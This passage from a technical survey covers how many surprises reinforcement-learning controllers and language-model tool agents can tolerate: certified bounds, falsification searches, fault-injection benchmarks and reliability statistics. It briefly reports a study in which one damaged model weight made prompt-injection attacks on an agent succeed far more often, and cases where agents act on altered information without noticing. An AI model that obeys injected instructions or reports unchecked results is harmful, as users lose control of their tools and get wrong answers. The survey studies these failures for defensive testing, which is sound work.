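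$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}[X].$$

With $\beta=-0.5$, for example, an agent that averages 10 with a variance of 4 scores about 9, so an agent that always earns 9.5 ranks above it.

Li and colleagues give their attacker a total budget for the whole run, but their derivation assumes that the attacker spends it all on the first observation. They take this step from Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who proved that, for total reward under Gaussian noise, one can derive the worst-case bound by replacing any attacker with one that spends its whole budget at the start. This holds even if the original attacker waits for a critical moment, as a real one probably would, or otherwise reacts to events during the run. *CROP*, by contrast, covers only attackers that don't react, according to Mu and colleagues.

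Li and colleagues also found that training more cautiously can raise the certified bound. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$, then fell at $-0.8$. The benefit was greatest for large attack budgets.

A machine maintenance task suggests why. The machine wears out at random, and the agent can repair it early for a cost of 2 or wait until it is almost worn out and pay 5. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold. A cautious agent sets a lower threshold, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change its decision. But if the threshold is too low, the agent wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

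### Searching for a small change that causes a failure

One failure is enough to establish an upper bound on tolerance. If a tester finds three wheel slips that make a robot crash, the robot's tolerance number is at most two. Searching for such a failure is called falsification. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), falsification scales better than verification and requires far fewer assumptions about the network, because the search doesn't have to be exhaustive.

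Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, use falsification to study changes in dynamics, which observation certificates leave out. They describe the environment by a list of parameters, such as a vehicle's mass or the strength of its steering. A deviation $\delta$ is a set of parameter values that stays the same throughout a run, and $\delta_0$ is the set of normal values. The controller's tolerance is the largest set $\Delta$ of deviations such that

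$$\rho(\varphi,\sigma)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta\text{ and every run }\sigma\text{ possible under }\delta.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the guarantee, written in signal temporal logic, and $\rho$ is the margin by which the run meets it. If a signal must stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, then $\rho=2$. A negative $\rho$ means the run broke the guarantee.

Computing all of $\Delta$ is intractable for a neural controller in a random environment, so the researchers look for the violating deviation closest to normal:

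$$\min_\delta\|\delta-\delta_0\|\quad\text{such that some run under }\delta\text{ has }\rho<0.$$

They concentrate on small deviations because these are more likely in practice. An enormous change in steering strength would probably make any controller fail, and finding that out would not help its designer.

The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes deviations, and the lower layer simulates the system up to 100 times for each one, looking for the run that comes closest to breaking the guarantee or breaks it by the most. The upper layer then uses these results to propose new deviations nearer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. With 100 deviations, the search takes up to 10,000 simulations.

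Two deviations can have almost the same $\rho$, which gives the upper layer little guidance on where to search. The search therefore also uses a heuristic that compares the worst run under each deviation with the worst run under normal conditions. In one task, a car must drive between two boundaries without speeding. Two deviations at similar distances from normal had $\rho$ values of 0.130 and 0.125, but their worst runs had similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 to the worst normal run. The lower similarity suggests that the car is starting to behave differently, so the search should continue in that direction.

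Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six systems, running each search three times. For comparison, they used existing tools to run a one-layer search with the same number of simulations. This search combined distance and $\rho$ in a single score. The table shows the distance from normal of the closest violation found.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
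|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| ACC (adaptive cruise control) | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| WTK (water tank) | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Each distance is an upper bound, so the tightest bound for a system is the smallest distance in its row. The Cartpole controller can't tolerate every deviation up to 0.256, and the LunarLander controller can't tolerate every deviation up to 0.020. Either may still tolerate much larger changes in other directions, because $\Delta$ can have any shape.

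The two systems have different parameters, and the distances depend on the range that the researchers chose for each parameter, so the table doesn't show that the Cartpole controller is 13 times as tolerant as the LunarLander one. The criterion is strict, since a single bad run counts as a violation even if it is very unlikely. Because each deviation lasts for a whole run, the distances can't be converted to a number of surprises.

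### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because it may have missed one. In the LunarLander row, three one-layer searches with 10,000 simulations each found no violation, but the two-layer search found one just 0.020 from normal. A tester with only the one-layer search might have concluded that the controller was very tolerant.

Attacks on observations can be misleading in the same way. Sun and colleagues attacked their S-DQN agent in the game Freeway, where it scored 34.0 without interference. A standard attack lowered the score only to 32.0, but an attack of the same size that they designed to account for the agent's deliberate noise lowered it to 6.6. In another game, RoadRunner, the agent kept more than a third of its score under the standard attack but scored zero under the new one.

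A failed search is more informative when a certificate covers the same surprises. Besides its percentile bound, *CROP* has a method for games without randomness that finds the actions an attacker could cause at each step with perturbations of limited size. It then follows every run that could result and reports the lowest reward among them. For some agents, this lower bound equaled the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of attack sizes. Where the two are equal, no stronger attack exists within the size limit, provided the estimates behind the certificate are right. But the number of possible runs can grow very quickly, and in Pong the method gave useful bounds only for small perturbations.

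For most learned agents, the lower and upper bounds are far apart or apply to different kinds of surprise. For example, an observation certificate for a LunarLander agent can't be compared with the 0.020 that Zhang and colleagues found by changing the dynamics.

### Searching richer environments and repairing the agent

Later work extends falsification to environments that a short list of numbers can't describe. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) searches for a racetrack on which a self-driving car will crash by varying the track's curve, width and obstacles. The usual $\rho$ isn't well defined for this task, because the guarantee concerns regions of the track while the car's state includes other kinds of quantities. The search therefore needs another way to measure how close a run came to failure.

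When other agents are involved, the search also has to exclude failures that aren't the controller's fault. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) tests a ship's controller against the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The search controls the other vessel, which must also obey the rules. Otherwise the search could make that vessel ram the ship, and the resulting violation would not be evidence of a flaw in the controller. The researchers add the situations they find to the controller's training and repeat the search as training continues.

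Retraining changes the whole network, so it may introduce new failures, and any earlier bounds no longer apply. Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking actions that lead directly to an unsafe state isn't enough, because the decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier. Their method changes the controller only in selected regions of its input. It repaired unsafe controllers in three tasks, including adaptive cruise control and vehicle docking. Earlier test runs that never entered the changed regions remain valid for the repaired controller, so a tester needs to repeat only the others.

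## Testing language-model agents by injecting faults

A language-model agent consists of a model that writes text and a program that turns some of the text into actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a refund system, with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call with the tool's name and inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

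Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tools run on separate servers, so a tester can place a program between the servers and the agent to alter their messages without changing either side.

A language model is a neural network, like the controllers in the previous section, but the certificates described there don't transfer easily to it. They depend on adding small amounts of numerical noise to an observation, and a wrong price or a missing reply can't naturally be measured as an amount of noise. Researchers therefore use fault injection, deliberately causing faults and measuring how well the agent does.

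### Choosing the faults

The choice of faults largely determines the result. For their MCP-Injector tests, Iannillo and colleagues took the mix of faults from problems that people had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used GPT-4o to classify them. Most threads described no failure. In 13,824 of them, GPT-4o could identify both the type of failure and how long it persisted. The injector imitates six types:

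| Fault | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

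Permanent faults make up 91.3% of this mix. That share is probably higher than in everyday use, since few people report a dropped connection that fixes itself. The researchers therefore treat the mix as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail.

Other researchers chose their mix of faults by hand. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used mainly timeouts, server errors, network failures and rate limits (refusals because the agent has sent too many requests). *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined timeouts and rate limits with incomplete, outdated or rearranged data. Most of these faults can disappear if the agent tries again, so an agent that always retries could do well in both tests and badly in MCP-Injector's.

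### How much performance agents lose

Iannillo and colleagues tested two models on 25 tasks, running each model in three agent stacks (different versions of the program around the model). They ran each combination of model, stack and task three times in each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector installed but idle, and with faults. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

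Another language model scored each run from 0 to 10, and runs that didn't finish scored 0. The average score for completing the task was 8.08 with the injector idle and 3.23 with faults, a fall of 60%. Unfinished runs account for little of the fall. Agents finished between 88% and 97% of their runs with faults, depending on the model and stack. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the average still fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

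But much of the loss was unavoidable. A permanent fault affected every tool from the first call, and the injector selected a permanent explicit error in about two-thirds of the draws. In those runs no tool ever worked, so the agent could only answer from memory or admit that it couldn't do the task.

The scoring doesn't always reward the better of these responses. In one run, an agent explained that it couldn't use a map search and offered to try another approach, but scored 0 on every measure. Another agent converted units from memory instead of calling its conversion tool, so it never encountered the injected fault and scored 9.3. A user who needs checked figures may prefer the first agent's open admission of failure to an unchecked answer.

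To compare agents of different ability, the researchers used a resilience ratio:

$$\text{resilience ratio} = \frac{\text{score with faults}}{\text{score without faults}}.$$

They tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI models released in August 2025 with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. The estimated effect of the larger size on the ratio was $-0.009$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.39$ to $0.37$. The study detected no benefit from size, but the interval is wide compared with the ratio of the overall scores, $3.23/8.08 = 0.40$, so it does not rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", claims more than this evidence supports.

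When faults were injected, the larger model also finished a smaller share of its runs than the smaller model, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. The interval for this difference runs from $-0.2$ to 9.3 percentage points, and about half of the gap was already present without faults.

Rabanser and colleagues define fault robustness as a similar ratio of accuracies, with a maximum of 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right).$$

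The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on customer service and general research tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). With faults injected, most had a ratio close to 1. The researchers also calculated the ratio after changing data formats and after rewording the instructions. Rewording distinguished the models best, and several that coped well with faults did noticeably worse when a request contained typos or casual phrasing.

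Capping the ratio at 1 introduces a small bias. If faults have no effect on an agent, its accuracy with faults will still differ slightly by chance from its accuracy without them. The formula lowers any ratio above 1 to 1 but leaves ratios below 1 unchanged, so the agent's average ratio will be slightly below 1.

Gupta varies the fault rate, the wording and the number of repeated trials together. The outcome is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ trials of the same task:

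$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the wording has changed and $\lambda$ is the fault level. Requiring repeated success is a stricter test. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its trials are independent, it succeeds twice in a row only 81% of the time.

The experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with heavier rewording and irrelevant details. Faults lowered it by 7.5 percentage points in a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and by 10 points in a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. With both rewording and faults, the rate fell to 84.0%.

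Gupta also defines a critical threshold, the fault rate at which the success rate falls below an acceptable level. This is close to a tolerance number, but it is a rate instead of a count. Locating it would require testing many fault levels, and the experiments covered only $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

Some of the finer comparisons depend on very few runs. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits alone and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Each condition had 80 runs, so the difference is only two runs, 75 successes compared with 77.

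### Many agents met few faults or none

The number of faults an agent meets depends on the fault rate, which is how often the injector interferes, and on how many tool calls the agent makes. In the MCP-Injector tests, the stack from MCP-Bench, the benchmark whose method was used to generate the tasks, met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain's stack and 1.8 for OpenAI's. The larger model met an average of 4.6 and the smaller one 3.9. An agent that does worse than another may therefore be less tolerant of faults, or it may only have met more of them.

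The agent met no fault in 55 of the 450 runs (12.2%) with the injector active. It made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. Without these 55 runs, the average score falls by 67% instead of 60%.

Almost every fault that reached an agent was permanent. Only 9 of the 1,905 recorded faults were intermittent or transient, although these types made up almost 9% of the mix of faults to be injected. A permanent fault occurred on every call, while an intermittent fault had at most a 10% chance of occurring on any call, and the median run had only two calls. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about temporary faults.

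Agents that met more faults didn't score lower. Among finished runs with at least one fault, each extra fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher (interval $-0.004$ to 0.12). This doesn't mean that extra faults were harmless, because in most runs a single permanent fault had already done its damage at the first call, and agents that kept working then accumulated more failed calls. If we count permanent faults by cause, nearly every run contained at most one surprise, so we can't tell from these data what a second would do.

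Gupta's agents probably met few faults as well. At the level $\lambda = 0.2$, the published settings give each tool call a 17.5% chance of a fault. The tasks took about four calls on average, so the chance of meeting no fault is roughly

$$0.825^4 \approx 0.46.$$

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the figure may be higher still. Their fault rate is 20% per call, but in the code printed in the paper, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees a fault in only

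$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

of its calls, or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would have an 81% chance of meeting no fault.

Runs without faults push the resilience ratio towards 1. If a share $z$ of runs contains no fault, and agents keep a share $r$ of their normal performance in the others, the measured ratio is about

$$z + (1-z)r.$$

With $z = 0.81$, an agent whose success rate halves when it meets a fault would still have a ratio of about 0.90. If the experiments used the printed code, the near-perfect fault scores may be due more to a lack of faults than to the models' ability to handle them.

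### Retrying, switching and giving up

Iannillo and colleagues recorded what each agent did immediately after a failed call:

| Agent stack | Faults per run | Switched to another tool | Retried the same tool | Gave up on tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 8.6 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 2.3 | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1.8 | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The same two models ran in all three stacks, so these differences come from the surrounding program. The MCP-Bench stack prompts the model for a new plan after every round, and the model usually picks a different tool. The other two stacks end the run as soon as the model replies without a tool call, so a run can easily end before the task is done.

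Because a permanent fault here affected every tool, switching tools made less sense than it would if only one were broken. Giving up early saved time and may have done little harm. LangChain's stack kept the largest share of its normal score. Faults lowered the MCP-Bench stack's score by 0.93 points more than LangChain's (interval 0.01 to 1.86), and OpenAI's by 0.84 points more (interval $-0.08$ to 1.77). The stacks also met different numbers of faults, so this is weak evidence that one handles a given fault better than another.

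In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest sequence had 12 retries.

In Gupta's tests, where most faults were temporary, the ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52. Gupta attributes the difference to ReAct's simpler retry logic, but the difference may be due to chance. It is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly $-3$ to 31 even if every fault is treated as independent.

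A retry can also cause harm. Suppose an agent issues a refund but never receives the confirmation. If it tries again, the customer may receive the money twice, but if it assumes the first call worked, the customer may receive nothing.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem in the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The experiments replayed 96 recorded responses from GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rather than calling a live model, and injected ten kinds of fault, such as a lost reply or a crash just after an action. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

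Each of three simple versions of the software carried out an action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. The full version never did. It gave each action a permanent identifier, and the receiving system did not carry out more than one action with the same identifier. Engineers call such a request idempotent because sending it again has no further effect.

After a crash, the full version of the software checked the receiving system to determine whether an action had happened. When Xu disabled this check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after an action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An operator who counts only duplicate refunds would miss this failure.

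Because of its added protection, the full version completed actions at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It also marked an action as finished only if it could save a record of it, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when the storage failed. The trials reused only 24 constructed cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of trials on distinct cases would.

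### Wrong information without an error message

An explicit error at least tells the agent that something is wrong. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested what happens when the information an agent relies on changes without any warning. They altered one of four sources in each run:

- the user's request;
- the procedures the agent should follow;
- the context carried over from earlier in the conversation;
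- the descriptions of the tools.

The researchers used 12 kinds of alteration, each of which removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. They tested each model with all 12 on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, while Toolathlon contains long tasks that use several software applications. The researchers designed every alteration so that the agent could still complete the task, in some cases by asking the user for the missing information.

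The ten models were much newer than gpt-oss or GPT-4o. They included versions of DeepSeek-V4 from July and August 2026, as well as Kimi-K2.6, Hunyuan-3-High, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and the models in this table:

| Model | APEX-Agents, normal | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, normal | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
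| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model did worse with altered information, but a model's normal score poorly predicted how much it lost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest normal score on APEX-Agents and lost almost half of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than 5% of its score. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models, this trend could easily be due to chance.

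The most harmful kind of alteration also depended on the tasks. Changing the procedures did the most damage in APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most in Toolathlon.

One case shows how a small omission can ruin an answer. An agent had to calculate how much value a company would add by buying another business. The buyer was worth 17.1 times its annual earnings, the purchase price was 4.5 times the target's earnings, and those earnings were $466 million. The correct answer was

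$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The researchers removed the figure 17.1 from the notes carried over from the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a document the agent could open. The agent didn't look for it or ask the user. It reported $4.5 \times 466 = 2{,}097$ million, which is the purchase price.

The researchers examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task after an alteration but had completed it without one. In 27 of these runs, nothing in the agent's written reasoning suggested that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The agent did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that someone had changed its instructions, context or tools. An agent that misses alterations couldn't use a tolerance number to decide when to stop.

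A misleading tool description may be especially hard to notice, because the tool still works. False descriptions lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21 percentage points, a net loss of four successes in 19 runs. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5 points, a net loss of one success in 19 runs and one in 23, respectively.

Xu and colleagues also describe ToolMaze, a benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (2026) that tests whether agents change their plans after a tool fails, with or without an error message.

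*AgentPerturb* avoids most of the exposure problem because each run contained exactly one altered source. If an agent completes a task normally but fails it after one alteration, that suggests it can't tolerate even one surprise of that kind. However, *AgentPerturb* ran each version of a task only once per model. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents often succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where possible. Some failures after an alteration would therefore have happened without it.

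### Faults inside the model

Faults can also occur in the model itself. A memory error can change one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Graphics processors can usually correct a single wrong bit, so Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left the damaged weight in use for the whole run. Across 218 tasks, they carried out 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault.

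The main model tested was Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026. On smart-home tasks that require a single response, injected faults lowered its accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4%, so most of them did little damage.

In longer tasks, agents sometimes had a chance to correct themselves. The table shows how often they still completed the task after a malformed tool call or a "token storm". A malformed tool call is one the program can't carry out. In a token storm, the model repeats the same fragment of text until it reaches its output limit.

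| Model | Recovered from malformed tool calls | Recovered from token storms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that nothing had changed, or by checking the call against the tool's description, then sending a corrected one. They never recovered from a token storm because the test ended the run when a response contained no valid action. A different program might have discarded the response and asked the model again, although the damaged weight could have caused another storm.

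Average results across random faults can hide a dangerous one. The researchers tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads. On average, attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about as often with random faults as without them. The researchers then took one fault that had let an attack succeed and injected it in every task. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that involved the messaging service Slack. The agent still completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. One damaged weight can therefore seriously weaken a security guarantee while leaving ordinary performance almost unchanged. The researchers picked this fault for its effect, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

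### From a loss rate to a count

Most of these studies report how much performance an agent loses under certain conditions. Such a figure can't be converted into a tolerance number without further information. Suppose two agents each make five tool calls, and each call has a 20% chance of a fault. Agent A always survives one fault and always fails after two. Its success rate is the chance of meeting at most one fault:

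$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.74.$$

Agent B has a 30% chance of failing at each fault it meets. It therefore gets through each call with probability $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$, and its success rate is

$$0.94^5 \approx 0.73.$$

The test would show almost no difference between them. But agent A has a tolerance number of one, while agent B's is zero, because a single fault may make it fail.

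To distinguish the two, a tester needs to know how many faults occurred in each run and whether the agent succeeded. The studies differ in how much of this they provide:

| Study | Models | Faults in a run | Can readers recover a count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | From none to several dozen failed calls, usually with one cause | Yes, from the released fault logs and results |
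| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models, March 2024 to May 2026 | Random | Not from the reported ratios |
| Gupta | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2024 | Random, probably fewer than one on average | No, only total faults and recoveries |
| Xu and colleagues (*AgentPerturb*) | Ten models, several from mid-2026 | One altered source | Only whether an agent survives one |
| Xu (software study) | Captured responses from two models | Planned faults, mostly one | No, the preprint gives totals without the full data |
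| Rubey and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B, all 2026 | One damaged weight | Only how often agents survive one |

The MCP-Injector logs contain too few temporary faults to estimate how many an agent can tolerate. A reader could choose a passing score, group the runs by number of failed calls and calculate each group's pass rate. But in most runs the failed calls had a single permanent cause, so the groups would differ mainly in how long the agents kept calling broken tools.

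The age of the models is another limitation. The study with the most useful logs tested models that are now more than a year old, and those Gupta tested are about two years old. *AgentPerturb* covers much newer models but never gives an agent more than one altered source. None of the six studies increases the number of separate faults in a run step by step until the agent fails.

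## Estimating a tolerance number from test runs

A tester can measure an agent's tolerance by injecting one surprise per run, then two, then three, and recording how often the guarantee still holds. A learned agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions, so the result has to be a probability, which a limited number of runs can only estimate. The definition and procedure proposed below combine the counts that researchers compute for finite models with the statistics that engineers use to test hardware.

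### A tolerance number that allows for chance

Fix the agent, the guarantee, a set of tasks, the kind of surprise and a rule for when surprises arrive. Let $q(j)$ be the probability that the guarantee holds on a run in which exactly $j$ surprises reach the agent. If the acceptable failure rate is $\delta$, the tolerance number is

$$k_\delta = \max\{k : q(j) \ge 1-\delta \text{ for every } j = 0, 1, \dots, k\}.$$

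Suppose a refund agent keeps its guarantee on 99% of runs without surprises, and on 98%, 96% and 91% of runs with one, two and three wrong prices. Its tolerance number is two for $\delta = 0.05$ and at least three for $\delta = 0.1$. If it kept the guarantee on only 90% of runs without surprises, it would have no tolerance number for $\delta = 0.05$.

The definition covers every smaller number of surprises because an agent sometimes handles more surprises better than fewer. An agent might accept one wrong price without question but become suspicious after two and check the rest. A test with two wrong prices would then miss the weakness.

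For an agent that works continuously, the tester can count surprises per burst. The agent starts fully recovered and faces a burst of $j$ surprises. It passes if it keeps its guarantee and recovers fully within $b$ clean steps. The burst tolerance is the largest $k$ such that the agent passes each burst of up to $k$ surprises with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Unlike a controller with an exact proof, an agent with this tolerance isn't guaranteed to survive an unlimited number of bursts. If the probability holds from every recovered state, the agent survives $m$ bursts with probability at least $(1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this lower bound is only about 60% for ten bursts. To promise 95% over ten bursts, the tester needs a $\delta$ of about 0.005.

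### How many runs a claim needs

Engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone developed the basic arithmetic in the 1920s to inspect shipments of parts, according to Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*. If an agent keeps its guarantee with probability $R$ and the runs are independent, it passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $R^n$. To claim a reliability of at least $R$ with confidence $C$, the tester needs enough runs without a failure to make $R^n$ no larger than $1-C$:

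$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, the tester needs 299. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a true reliability below 95% would pass all 59 runs less than 5% of the time.

One test record supports many pairs of reliability and confidence, so a reliability figure means little without its confidence level. Benedict calculates that five tests without a failure support 90% reliability at 41% confidence, 80% at 67%, or 50% at 97%.

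A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good agents. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) also describes plans that allow some failures but require more runs. The run counts below are for 95% confidence and come from *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), which applies the same mathematics to nuclear safety calculations. The last column is calculated from the binomial distribution.

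| Failures allowed | Runs to show 95% reliability | Runs to show 99% reliability | Chance that an agent with 98% reliability passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |

The tester has to choose a plan before seeing any results. An agent with exactly 95% reliability passes the 59-run test about 5% of the time, but if the tester allows up to five attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%. Even a pass without retries may not repeat. An agent with 98% reliability that has just passed the test would fail a second one 70% of the time. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pal and Makai (2004) criticised the 95/95 method for a similar reason, because repeating the calculation may well give a higher limit.

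This approach is impractical when failures must be very rare. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. With no failures in $n$ runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so a limit of one in a billion needs about three billion runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to reduce this number by first proving that most inputs can't cause a failure. If the unproved inputs make up a thousandth of expected use, three million runs on those inputs are enough. However, such proofs are seldom available for large neural networks.

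Recording how narrowly the agent passed can also reduce the number of runs needed. Benedict estimated that showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence takes about 1,200 pass-or-fail tests, but perhaps only six if the tester measures a quantity and assumes how it is distributed. For a robot, that quantity could be its closest distance to the obstacle. This reduction depends entirely on the assumed distribution, and Benedict warned that using that distribution to predict extreme cases could be grossly misleading.

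### Increasing the number of surprises

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure close to the one needed here. It tests a reinforcement-learning policy that can be queried but not inspected. A run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit, so a policy can't pass by stopping before it does anything dangerous. The procedure adds noise to the policy's observations and actions, tests each combination of noise levels on independent runs, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. It accepts those levels only if the bound is low enough.

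To estimate a tolerance number, the tester replaces the noise level with a number of surprises. The steps are:

1. Write down the guarantee and build an automatic check for it. A guarantee such as "never refunds more than the limit" should have its own check and not be part of an average score, which could hide rare but serious failures.
2. Choose the kind of surprise, the acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and the number of failures allowed.
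3. Choose when the surprises will arrive, and log those that actually reach the agent.
4. Test the agent without surprises, then with one, two and so on, until it fails the test at some number. Report the last number at which it passed.

Testing in upward order keeps the chance of reporting too high a number from growing with the number of steps. When GS and colleagues test many noise levels, each bound has its own chance of being wrong, so with 100 levels and 90% confidence at each, up to ten bounds could be wrong on average. In the upward test, suppose the agent's reliability first falls below 95% at three surprises. The tester can report three or more, which would be too high, only if the agent passes the test at three. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many steps the test includes.

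This method takes many runs and may stop too early. To show a tolerance of six, the tester needs seven tests, one for each number of surprises from zero to six, or $7 \times 59 = 413$ runs if no failures are allowed. Even an agent that is 99% reliable in every test has only a 1.6% chance of passing all seven. Allowing three failures in 153 runs per test raises that chance to 61%, but it also raises the total to 1,071 runs. If the tester assumes that extra surprises never help, a single test with six surprises is enough. This assumption is safest when the agent cannot learn from one surprise how to handle the next.

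Before the formal test, a short exploratory test can find the right range. An agent that succeeds in 70% of runs gets through ten runs without a failure only 3% of the time, while one that succeeds in 95% does so 60% of the time. The tester can try one, two, four and eight surprises with ten runs each, discard the numbers that are clearly too high, and start the formal test with new runs. Reusing the exploratory runs would favour numbers at which the agent had been lucky.

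The tester can also fit a smooth curve to the pass rates at all the numbers of surprises tested. This usually takes fewer runs, because results at two and four surprises help estimate the rate at three. The curve is useful between tested numbers but unreliable beyond them, because it can miss a sudden drop. For example, the three-copy memory described earlier always survives two losses but always fails at the third, so a curve fitted to results for up to two losses would give no warning.

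### When one surprise affects the next

In the simplest model, the agent absorbs each surprise with the same probability, whatever happened before. If that probability is 0.97 and the agent never fails without a surprise, then $q(j) = 0.97^j$. The agent keeps its guarantee on 91.3% of runs with three surprises and 88.5% of runs with four, so its tolerance number is three for 90% reliability. For 95% it is one, and for 99% it is zero.

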